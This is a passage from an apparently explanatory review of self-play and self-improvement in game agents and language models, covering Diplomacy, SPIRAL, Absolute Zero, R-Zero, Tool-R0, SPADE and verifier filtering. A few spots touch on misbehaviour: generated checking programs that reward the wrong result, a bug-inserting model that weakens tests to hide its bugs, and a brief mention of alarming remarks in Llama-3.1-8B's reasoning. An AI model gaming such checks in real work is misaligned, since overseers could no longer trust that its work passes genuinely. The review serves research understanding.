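| Other-play and extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods can't be told apart by their self-play scores, so those scores are a poor guide to how an agent will cooperate with others.

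Hu and colleagues also had 20 people from a board game club play with two of the agents. The people averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its success with similar agents did not carry over to people.

Other-play needs a programmer to list the symmetries, and it would not teach an agent English. Another solution is to give every player the same conventions. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) asks coding agents to write Hanabi programs that follow a published set of human conventions, and measures each program's score with partners that other agents wrote independently.

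### Diplomacy

Diplomacy combines cooperation and competition. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to control a majority of its 34 supply centres. Only one can win outright, but a player without allies makes little progress. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they can cooperate only through their moves. For example, one player's army may need another's support, which works only if the two orders match exactly.

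Bakhtin and colleagues' agent DORA started from random weights and trained by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, its average score against top human players was 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. As with KataGo, a program trained to exploit DORA could still beat it, and did so 90.5% of the time.

Self-play worked much less well with seven players. A player who is as good as the other six should score about 14.3% on average. One DORA playing with six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent that had learned from human games, scored 11.0%, and one SearchBot playing with six DORAs scored 1.1%. Both probably did poorly because each agent had learned to play with others like itself. Two separate runs of DORA confirmed this by learning incompatible ways to play. A single agent from one run, playing with six from the other, scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which run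 it came from.

The next agent, Diplodocus, kept its play close to that of people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, changed what each player maximises to

u(π) − λ · D_KL(π ‖ τ)

where *u* is the expected score of the policy π, τ is a policy that imitates human players, and D_KL measures how far apart the two are. A large λ makes the agent copy people, while a small one lets it pursue the score. In training, Diplodocus simulated a mixture of players with different values of λ, and then used a low value itself. It thus learned to play well among people without copying their mistakes.

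In a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people, the two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, ranking first and third among the 43 participants who had played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, but the results are convincing evidence that it is better than DORA.

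Starting from human play alone was not enough. In a separate comparison among a mix of agents, an agent that first learned to imitate people and then trained by ordinary self-play scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28–29% for Diplodocus. The first agent's play moved away from human play as it trained. The penalty in GRPO that keeps a language model close to a reference copy works similarly to the one in Diplodocus.

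### Language models in zero-sum games

Researchers can keep AlphaGo Zero's conditions by having language models play zero-sum games. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu et al., 2024) used a word game in which an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word, while the defender tries to guess it. A program decides the winner by checking for the word. After three rounds of self-play, LLaMA-2-7B's average score on eight language and reasoning tests had risen from 49.17 to 52.58. But the model had first been trained to imitate GPT-4's games, and a version trained on both this imitation and ordinary instruction data reached 51.20 without self-play, so self-play itself added perhaps 1.4 points.

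*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) reports larger gains. Its models played tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker game with three cards, and a trading game. Each model played both sides, received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and then took tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The table below shows average scores on eight tests. The middle column is for models that imitated 25,000 games by a stronger model instead of learning through self-play.

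| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The minimax guarantee can't explain these results, because it concerns winning the game, not mathematics. Liu and colleagues argue that games teach habits useful elsewhere, such as working through a problem case by case. They found this habit in 72% of the late-training game transcripts they analysed and 71% of the mathematics solutions.

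It seems more likely that the games mostly strengthened habits the models already had. Training on three-card poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, and such a simple game can't contain much mathematics. The gains were also much smaller for the two models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length. Even in the games, the trained model was only slightly better than an ordinary instruction-tuned model that had not practised them. Across six different games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the trained model won 59.5% of the time, the instruction-tuned model 57.6%, and the base model 18.7%.

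Self-play provided opponents of matching strength. The model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against the version of itself from 16 training steps earlier. A model trained instead against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but it improved less on the reasoning tests than the self-play model did.

Playing both sides also caused a problem because the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so some rewards depend more on the model's role than on how well it plays. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract from each reward the average for that role in that game. If the first player averages 0.3, a win counts as 0.7 and a draw as −0.3. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

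### Negotiation

Most uses of language are at least partly cooperative. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, studied a game called Deal or No Deal, in which they could vary the amount of cooperation. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, which have different values to each of them. They discuss the division, and then each privately submits a list of what they will take. If the two lists don't add up to the full set, both players score 0. Otherwise, a player whose own items are worth X and whose partner's are worth Y receives

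R = X + λY

With λ = 1, the players share a total score and the game is fully cooperative. With λ = 0, each player benefits from a good deal for itself but needs the other's agreement. With λ = −1, the game is zero-sum.

In each round of training, GPT-3.5 played 500 games with itself, and Liao and colleagues fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores. They then had people play with the models. The table below shows the average scores before training and the best average scores after it.

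| Game | With itself | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Partly competitive (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |

These are large gains in games where the guarantee doesn't apply, and most of them carried over to games with people. However, the models mainly learned to complete the game rather than to negotiate. In the partly competitive version, the share of self-play games that ended in a deal rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. Dividing the scores by these percentages gives about 6 points per deal both before and after training. In games with people, the deals the model reached were no better in later rounds than in earlier ones. The cooperative model's scores with people had also begun to fall by the tenth round.

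Self-play failed in the zero-sum version, the only one of the three versions with a guarantee. The model learned to list what its partner should receive instead of what it would take itself. If the players agree that the model will take two of three books, two copies of the model write "one" and "two", which still adds up to three. With a human partner, both players write "one" and the deal fails. In preliminary tests, about 95% of games with people ended without a deal.

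The guarantee would not have helped much here anyway, because an unbeatable strategy for the zero-sum version can be useless for teaching a model to negotiate. A player who claims every item can never lose, since either the deal fails and both players score 0, or the partner accepts and gets nothing.

Human language probably explains much of the success in the other two versions. In the card example, two players who start without a convention will settle on one by chance. But suppose human text has already taught a model to use red for urgent 90% of the time. A player who follows this convention will match a copy of the model 90% of the time, and one who reverses it will match only 10%. Self-play will then strengthen the human convention in every training run, and the trained model will still understand people. Similarly, GPT-3.5 already knew what "I'll take the two hats" means, so it didn't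 have to invent a code.

This protection is weaker where the model's initial behavior is unreliable. GPT-3.5 was instructed to list its own items, but it rarely completed a deal at first, so a few accidental successes with reversed lists could make up much of its training data. Liao and colleagues conclude that a model needs a reasonable chance of succeeding in the *desired* way before self-play begins. Two weaker models they tried, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, succeeded too rarely to improve.

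Liao and colleagues suggest two further explanations. A model that has learned from the writing of many people may act like a population of partners, which would make it harder to develop a private convention with itself. Alternatively, ten rounds may have been too few for one to develop. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Earlier negotiation models did drift away from ordinary English during self-play.

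Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on only 300 games between people also raised its score with people in the partly competitive version to 4.8, almost as high as ten rounds of self-play had. Two rounds of self-play after this fine-tuning raised it to 5.7.

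## Models that set their own problems

Solving a mathematics problem, fixing a program and booking a flight are tasks without an opponent. Most "self-play" for language models therefore replaces the opponent with a *proposer*, which writes problems for a *solver* to attempt. One model can play both roles, or two copies can take one each. *Absolute Zero* traces the idea to work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in the early 2000s, in which one agent invented questions for another to answer.

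With a proposer, the solver never runs out of problems, and the problems can become harder as the solver improves. But a proposer's quality is difficult to judge. In Go, an opponent that wins has exposed a real weakness in the player, because both must follow the same rules. A proposer can defeat any solver by posing an impossible problem, such as finding the area of a triangle without its dimensions. When the solver fails, the problem may be hard, impossible, or paired with a wrong answer.

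For this reason, the two roles can't simply play a zero-sum game. A proposer rewarded whenever the solver failed would learn to write impossible problems, while rewarding it for the solver's successes would teach it to write trivial ones. The best problems are those the solver would improve by practising. Measuring this directly would mean training a copy of the solver on each problem and testing it afterwards, which would take far too much compute. Researchers instead estimate a problem's value, usually from how often the solver succeeds. The minimax argument doesn't apply to this arrangement, so the results depend on how good the estimate is.

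### Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero uses short Python programs as problems. In each step of training:

1. The model reads six earlier problems and writes a different one, consisting of a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing, gives two different outputs, or uses a forbidden module, such as the one for random numbers.
3. The system hides part of the problem, and the model tries to work out what is missing.
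4. Python checks the answer.
5. A training update rewards the model for its work in both roles.

Suppose the model writes a program that adds up the squares of the odd numbers in a list, with the input [1, 2, 3]. Python runs it and returns 10. This can lead to three kinds of task:

- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output, 10.
- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output, and has to find an input that produces it. It could answer [3, 1], since any input that gives 10 is correct.
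- **Induction.** The solver has to write the program. For this task, the proposer takes an existing program and adds several new inputs and a short description. The solver sees the description and half of the input-output pairs, and Python tests its program on the others.

People supplied only one problem, a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues write that the model could have started without it.

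To reward the proposer, the system has the model attempt each new problem eight times. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted one. The training method compares each reward with one of six averages, one for each combination of role and kind of task, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same problem.

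Zhao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models from Alibaba: Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it further trained on code. They tested the models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems. The table below compares the two models with models that learned from problems people had prepared.

| Starting model | Training method | Human-prepared examples | Code | Mathematics | Average |
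|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | AceCoder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

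The paper's main claim is that the coder model's average of 50.4 beats the previous best, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points. But the two were trained from different starting models, and when both start from Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero is ahead by 1.8 points. Several models trained on human-prepared mathematics problems also scored higher in mathematics than either Absolute Zero model, with averages as high as 45.8. Absolute Zero is therefore more fairly described as competitive with training on human-prepared problems. This is still impressive, because none of its practice problems resembled the mathematics tests.

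Part of the large gains in mathematics probably comes from abilities that the models already had but rarely used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions, averages 46.7 without Absolute Zero training, almost the same as Qwen2.5-7B with it. Some of the tests are also very small. On AIME 2024, the coder model rose from 6.7% to 20.0%, or from two correct answers to six.

Among the coder models, larger ones gained more. The average score rose by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7-billion, and 13.2 for the 14-billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, gained only 3.2 points and sometimes wrote alarming remarks in its reasoning.

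Zhao and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using Qwen2.5-7B. The average score fell from 46.8 to 43.3 when the model trained only on deduction tasks, and to 43.8 when it trained on deduction and abduction but not induction. It also fell to 43.8 when the proposer no longer received earlier problems, perhaps because its new ones were less varied. Removing the proposer's reward lowered the average only to 45.4.

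### R-Zero

Most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to train models without one. Their proposer writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, and training treats the solver's most common answer to each question as correct, using it as a pseudo-label. The proposer also writes an answer, but R-Zero doesn't use it.

The proposer and solver start as copies of the same model and train in turn. While the proposer trains, the solver stays frozen and answers each new question ten times. If *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

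r = max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½| − repetition penalty)

Each question's penalty is the share of the batch with similar wording. If 32 of the 128 questions in a batch are near-copies of each other, each loses 0.25.

The proposer then writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and a data gate keeps the questions on which three to seven answers agree. The solver trains on these with GRPO, receiving a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other. The next round begins with the proposer training against the improved solver.

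After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.9, although other results in the same paper give the final average as 49.1. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 48.6 to 53.7, and two Llama-based models gained between 2 and 3 points. The 4-billion-parameter model's average on three general reasoning tests rose by 4.8 points, from 26.3 to 31.2, although the abstract gives the gain as 7.54.

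Huang and colleagues also tested models trained with Absolute Zero. R-Zero had the higher mathematics average with all four starting models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. This comparison favours R-Zero because it trained the models on mathematics, while Absolute Zero trained them on programming. On general reasoning, Absolute Zero scored higher with one of the four models, 16.0 to 11.1.

The pseudo-labels became less accurate as the questions became harder. Huang and colleagues measured this by having stronger models answer samples of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 200 per round and Google's Gemini answered 500. The table below shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

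| Round | Average on mathematics tests | Pseudo-labels correct, according to GPT-4o | Pseudo-labels correct, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42.2% |

The two judges disagree by up to 14 points, so the exact accuracy is uncertain, but it fell steeply by both measures. Most of the improvement came in the first round, when the labels were most accurate. The solver's score rose slightly in the third round, even though about half of the labels were wrong by Gemini's count, and fell in the fourth.

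The questions got harder. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's.

Removing the data gate lowered the average on general reasoning from 31.2 to 26.7, almost to its starting level. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics average from 49.1 to 45.8.

### The two rewards compared

Absolute Zero's *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that are correct, while R-Zero's *p* is the share whose answers agree. The table below gives both rewards for eight attempts, before any repetition penalty. R-Zero used ten attempts, but *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, uses eight. The last column is the variance, s(1 − s) or p(1 − p), which measures how much the attempts differ.

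| Attempts that are correct (Absolute Zero) or agree (R-Zero) | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero has no value for zero because the most common answer always agrees with itself.

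Absolute Zero's reward is highest for a single success, but a proposer that aims for one success in eight will often get none and earn nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is *q*, the expected reward is

(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸

Absolute Zero most encourages problems that the solver gets right about 26% of the time, while R-Zero most encourages questions on which half of the answers agree.

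Huang and colleagues justify their choice with a result from earlier research, which puts a lower bound on how far the solver is from an optimal one. The bound is proportional to the variance of the solver's rewards, which is greatest when it succeeds half the time. However, R-Zero measures how often the solver's answers agree with its most common answer, which equals its success rate only if that answer is right.

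An ambiguous question can earn the proposer as much reward as a hard one. The solver might answer the question "How many days are there from 3 March to 10 March?" with 7 in four attempts and, counting both dates, with 8 in four others. The proposer would then earn the maximum reward of 1, the same as for a difficult geometry problem that the solver got right in four of eight attempts. R-Zero's data gate would also keep the ambiguous question, since it accepts questions on which about half of the answers agree. The solver would then learn that one reasonable reading is wrong.

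A shared mistake can have a similar effect. If six of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, the proposer earns 0.5 and that answer becomes the pseudo-label. Absolute Zero checks answers by running Python, so it would mark those six attempts wrong.

Running the program gives the right answer but doesn't show whether the problem is worth solving. The solver may fail three times out of four on a program that multiplies several long numbers, yet learn little from it except arithmetic. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which describes a system that learns to use tools on images, makes a related criticism of R-Zero's reward. The reward measures how uncertain the solver is, which doesn't show whether a problem calls for a tool.

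*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several variants of the solver disagree. Disagreement might identify questions that are hard for more than one reason, but the variants could also disagree because a question is ambiguous.

### Tasks that come with a solution

An agent's task is harder to check than a calculation, because it usually involves several actions and can have more than one acceptable result. The proposer can show that such a task is possible by completing it first.

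*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. The proposer tries out a set of tools and then writes an instruction, a program that checks the result, an example solution, and some examples of failure. If the task is to exchange a pair of shoes for a larger size, the program could check the shop's database for the right order number and the new size. The system keeps the task only if the program accepts the solution and rejects the failures. The solver then trains on the task, with the program's output as its reward. This training more than doubled the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tool-use benchmarks.

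The failure examples are meant to catch a checking program that accepts incorrect results. But the same model writes them, so they may not cover every way to get the task wrong. In the shoe example, the program might accept an exchange that also cancels the rest of the order.

Repairing software is a more natural source of solutions, since a working program is the solution to any bug added to it. In self-play SWE-RL, which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues at Meta introduced in December 2025, one model both inserts and repairs bugs in real software projects. To insert a bug, it changes the code so that some tests fail, and weakens other tests to hide the problem. The system confirms that the failing tests passed before the change. The model then tries to repair the code, guided by the tests that the bug broke. A failed repair can be the starting point for a more complicated bug.

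The reward for inserting a bug resembles Absolute Zero's. It is higher when fewer repairs succeed, but there is a penalty if all or none of them do. The method raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. The model also did better throughout training than a version that learned from problem descriptions and tests prepared by people. The improvement carried over to a different format, since the benchmarks describe problems in words and the model had trained only on bugs specified by tests.

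Explorer-Zero, the system for everyday apps described earlier, also has its proposer complete each task first and uses the saved result to check the solver's work.

### Tool-R0

In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the right software tool without running any tools. Their proposer writes a user's request, a list of invented tools, and the correct call. For a request to book a flight, the call would name the booking tool and fill in the city, the date and the number of passengers.

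A program checks that the call uses an available tool, that it includes all the required arguments, and that their values appear in the request. These checks can't determine whether the call does what the user wanted, so the solver also rates how well the request, the available tools and the call fit together, from 1 to 5.

The reward for difficulty depends on how many of the solver's eight attempts match the proposer's call. It is 1 for two to six matches, about 0.58 for one or seven, 0.11 for eight, and 0 for none. Acikgoz and colleagues gave the full reward over this wide a range because eight attempts give an imprecise estimate of the success rate. They made the reward fall gradually outside the range so that a proposer whose problems are slightly too hard or too easy still gets a signal about which way to adjust. When the reward dropped suddenly to 0 instead, the solver's average accuracy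 was 44.1% rather than 47.8%.

In each of three rounds, the proposer writes 10,000 tasks. The system removes near-copies and tasks on which the solver's answers are inconsistent, then selects 2,000 for training, ordered from easy to hard. By the third round, a typical task has grown from one short sentence and one tool to a trip with five requirements, for which the solver must book a flight and a hotel with matching dates.

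Acikgoz and colleagues report that the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 47.8%. The same model reached 43.6% to 46.1% after training on four existing datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples. A 3-billion-parameter model gained much less, rising from 44.0% to 48.5%.

The benchmarks compare the model's tool call with a reference call, so they test whether it can write correct calls, which is what it practised, but not whether it can recover when a tool returns an error. The proposer and solver also started as copies of the same model, so they may agree on a wrong call.

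### SPADE

Liu and colleagues' SPADE has the most ambitious proposer of these systems. The proposer writes whole environments as programs, including the reward rules. These environments can be games or sets of simulated tools connected to a database.

The proposer also writes a hint for each environment, and the solver plays both with and without it. The gap between its average rewards, called the *regret*, is part of the proposer's reward:

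regret = average reward with the hint − average reward without it

In one game, the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, for a regret of 0.35. Regret is zero for an impossible game, because the hint doesn't help, and for an easy one, because the solver wins without it. Regret distinguishes hard games from impossible ones better than a success rate does, since a game that the solver never wins might be either.

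Regret can be high even when practising a game would teach the solver nothing, for example if the game asks for a password and the hint contains it. Liu and colleagues instruct the proposer not to reveal the exact answer, but in another of their examples the hint gave away most of the solution, and the average reward rose from 0 to 1. Regret makes up only 40% of the proposer's final reward. The other 60% depends on the solver's success rate and is highest when the solver wins between 40% and 60% of the time, so a password game would score badly on that part.

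SPADE's proposer also relies on human writing. It reads passages from 15,000 mathematics and science documents for games, and from 15,000 documents about code for tools. A proposer with no outside material tends to repeat itself. On a measure of diversity where 1 means every environment is different, SPADE scored 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without them. SPADE also keeps a record of earlier environments and creates variations on those with high regret.

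Training with SPADE raised the average score of the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters, from 50.2 to 58.3 across eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles. The same model reached 53.0 after training on RLVE, a set of 400 hand-engineered environments. Most of SPADE's gain came from the four puzzle tests, where scores rose by an average of 13 points, compared with about 3 on the other four.

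In a separate run with tool environments, the model's score rose from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, from 49.0 to 54.7 on the multi-turn part of BFCL, and from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench. Liu and colleagues observe that the gain was largest on the benchmark whose tasks most resembled the generated ones.

The proposer writes the program that decides whether the solver succeeded. SPADE checks that each environment runs, and for tool environments, a language model also checks that the tools can meet every requirement. A program can pass these checks and still reward the wrong thing. For example, the program for a generated shop might count a refund as complete when the agent has only looked up the order.

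### What people supplied

All of these systems start from a model trained on human text. The table below shows what else people supplied and one kind of bad problem that each system's checks could miss.

| System | What decides whether the solver succeeded | What people supplied | What the checks could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | The three kinds of task and one trivial program | Tedious problems that teach little |
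| R-Zero | The solver's most common answer | Instructions to write competition-style mathematics problems | Ambiguous questions and common mistakes |
| Self-Challenging agents | A program written by the proposer | Tools and the data they work on | A program that accepts a wrong result |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Software tests | Real software projects, ready to run | Bugs unlike those that programmers make |
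| Explorer-Zero | The saved result of the proposer's own actions | Working apps | Vague descriptions |
| Tool-R0 | The proposer's own tool call | A list of subject areas and settings for the number of tools and calls | A wrong call that the solver also makes |
| SPADE | A program written by the proposer | Documents and a list of skills to practise | A program that rewards the wrong result |

The instructions can contain a lot of human judgement. R-Zero's proposer, for example, must aim for problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The instructions also list fields of mathematics, such as algebra and geometry, and warn against reusing famous contest problems.

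### Does the proposer need to learn?

AlphaGo Zero's opponent improved automatically because the same network played both sides, but a proposer might need its own training to keep up with the solver. Four of the projects allow a rough test of this. The table below shows how many points the solver gained with the full method and when the proposer had no training of its own.

| System and model | Full method | Proposer without training |
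|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| Tool-R0, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.0 | 16.8 |
| SPADE, 30-billion-parameter model | 8.1 | 1.2 |

The comparison for SPADE is the least direct because the comparison solver practised on a fixed set of games that the original model had written in advance, so it also lacked new games during training.

Training the proposer helped in all four cases, but least in Absolute Zero. This may be because Absolute Zero uses one model for both roles, so its proposer changed whenever the solver did, even without a reward for writing problems. In the R-Zero and Tool-R0 comparisons, the proposer was a separate model that did not change.

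Using one model to both set and solve problems can also hurt performance. When Huang and colleagues tried this in R-Zero, the average mathematics score peaked after the first round, and only 33% of the pseudo-labels were correct by the third, compared with 49% for separate models. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. In Tool-R0, sharing one model reduced the solver's accuracy from 47.8% to 30.4%. Acikgoz and colleagues attribute this to conflicting updates, since the model is rewarded for different behaviour when inventing varied requests than when making precise tool calls.

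Absolute Zero and SPADE successfully used a single model both to set problems and to solve them. Both compare rewards only within each role. In both, a program determines the right answer, so a wrong answer can't count as correct just because the solver is overconfident.

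## How training on one's own output can raise ability

AlphaGo Zero, Absolute Zero and SPADE all got better by training on their own output. This works only if something makes the training data better than what the model usually produces. If a model writes ten solutions to a problem and trains on all ten, the training only reinforces what it already does.

AlphaGo Zero improved by training on moves it chose with the help of search. Search usually found better moves than the network's first choice, and the network learned to choose those moves without searching.

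### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same method and called it expert iteration. The "expert" is a slow tree search, and the "apprentice" is a fast neural network that learns to imitate it and then guides the next search. Anthony and colleagues compare this to a person whose analysis of positions improves their intuition, which makes their later analysis more productive.

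One test of the method used Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a grid. A network was first trained to imitate a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Without looking ahead, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search, so it played about as well as the search did. When the network was then used to guide the search, the guided version won 97% of its games against the plain one. Guidance made each simulation take twice as long, but spending that time on doubling the plain search's simulations would have won only 56% of games against the original.

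After more rounds of training, the program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer Hex champion, with the same number of simulations. Expert iteration also learned faster than REINFORCE, an older relative of GRPO that reinforces the moves from successful games without searching for better ones. One likely reason is that search can find strong moves the network would rarely try.

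Progress in each round is limited by how much better the expert is than the apprentice and how much of that advantage the apprentice learns. If search adds 200 Elo points and the network learns three quarters of that improvement, it gains 150. Even perfect imitation produces no gain when search adds nothing.

### Amplification

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applies the idea to tasks other than games. He describes tree search as one way to turn a policy into a better one. Another way would be to use a question-answering model many times, first to break a question into parts and then to answer each part. A model could also think for longer. Developers would then train the model to give the improved answer directly, and repeat the process.

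Christiano's aim was safety. A reward that captures what people want is hard to write, but a model already aligned with what people want might stay aligned when it reasons for longer.

This kind of training stops at a *fixed point*, where the extra thinking no longer changes the answer. In Go, the fixed point is likely to be strong play because the network's value estimates have to match the results of games. But if thinking for longer only makes a model more confident in a mistake, training settles on that mistake. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even when both players move at random. A chain of questions and answers has no such result to learn from. OpenAI similarly explains that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while amplification has to build one from smaller tasks.

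### Substitutes for search

Language-model projects mostly replace tree search with one or more of these:

- **Many attempts and a verifier.** The model tries a problem repeatedly and trains on the attempts that pass. GRPO does this, and so do most of the systems that set their own problems.
- **Longer reasoning.** *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) has a model solve addition problems by writing out the steps, then trains its next version to give the answers directly. The slow method produces the training targets for the fast one, as in AlphaGo Zero.
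- **Reflection.** The model criticises its answer and rewrites it.
- **Tools.** The model runs a program or looks something up. The result comes from outside the model, so the training data is no longer purely its own output.

Reflection is the least reliable of these when the model has no outside feedback. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models are largely unable to correct their own reasoning unaided and sometimes make it worse. They also describe a study in which nine models revised their own translations. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and corrected meaning less consistently. Reflection works better when the model can check an explicit requirement, such as a word limit.

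### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a set of problems and gets 300 right. A good verifier accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It keeps 285 right answers and 70 wrong ones, so 80% of the training set is right. Suppose instead that the model judges its own answers and accepts 60% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. It keeps 180 right answers and 350 wrong ones, so 34% of the training set is right, slightly more than the 30% before filtering.

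In general, if *p* is the share of right answers before filtering and *p′* the share afterwards,

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × a / b

where *a* is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The good verifier multiplies the odds by 9.5, and the self-judge multiplies them by only 1.2. If *a* equals *b*, the filter achieves nothing, however strict it is.

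Combining weak checks can help. Requiring an answer to pass two independent checks like the self-judge's raises the odds that an accepted answer is right by a factor of 1.44. But matching the good verifier would take 13 such checks, and only about one right answer in 770 would pass them all. Repeated checks by one model also tend to share the same mistakes, so they help less than this calculation suggests.

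Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the *generation–verification gap* as the accuracy of the answers after filtering minus their accuracy before. The gap is about 50 percentage points for the good verifier and 4 for the self-judge. A round of training raises accuracy by at least the gap minus whatever the model fails to absorb. The size of the gap and how much of it the model absorbs are the same two limits that Anthony and colleagues identified in expert iteration.

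Song and colleagues measure the gap for each question and then average the results. This matters because filtering a mixed set of answers can also change which questions it covers. If all 300 right answers came from easy questions, filtering with a perfect verifier would leave a training set with only right answers but no hard questions.

### Which answers models can check

Song and colleagues had models answer each question 128 times and judge their own answers. The table below shows the results for three Qwen2 models on trivia questions and small sudoku puzzles, with gaps in percentage points.

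| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The trivia gap is close to zero for all three models. A model that can't name the winner of an election usually can't pick out the right name either, so judging the answer takes the same information as producing it.

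Checking a sudoku grid is much easier than solving it, but only the largest model could check grids well enough to benefit from filtering, which raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models saw plenty of mathematics being checked in their training text, but little sudoku. A task that is easy to check in theory may still be hard for a particular model to check.

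On mathematics problems, larger models eliminated a larger share of their errors, at least with some ways of judging answers. The gap was larger when the verifier was stronger and smaller when the model producing the answers was stronger, since a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Requiring an answer to pass three kinds of check gave the 72-billion-parameter model a gap of 3.65 points, compared with 2.51 for the best single check. But the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of training.

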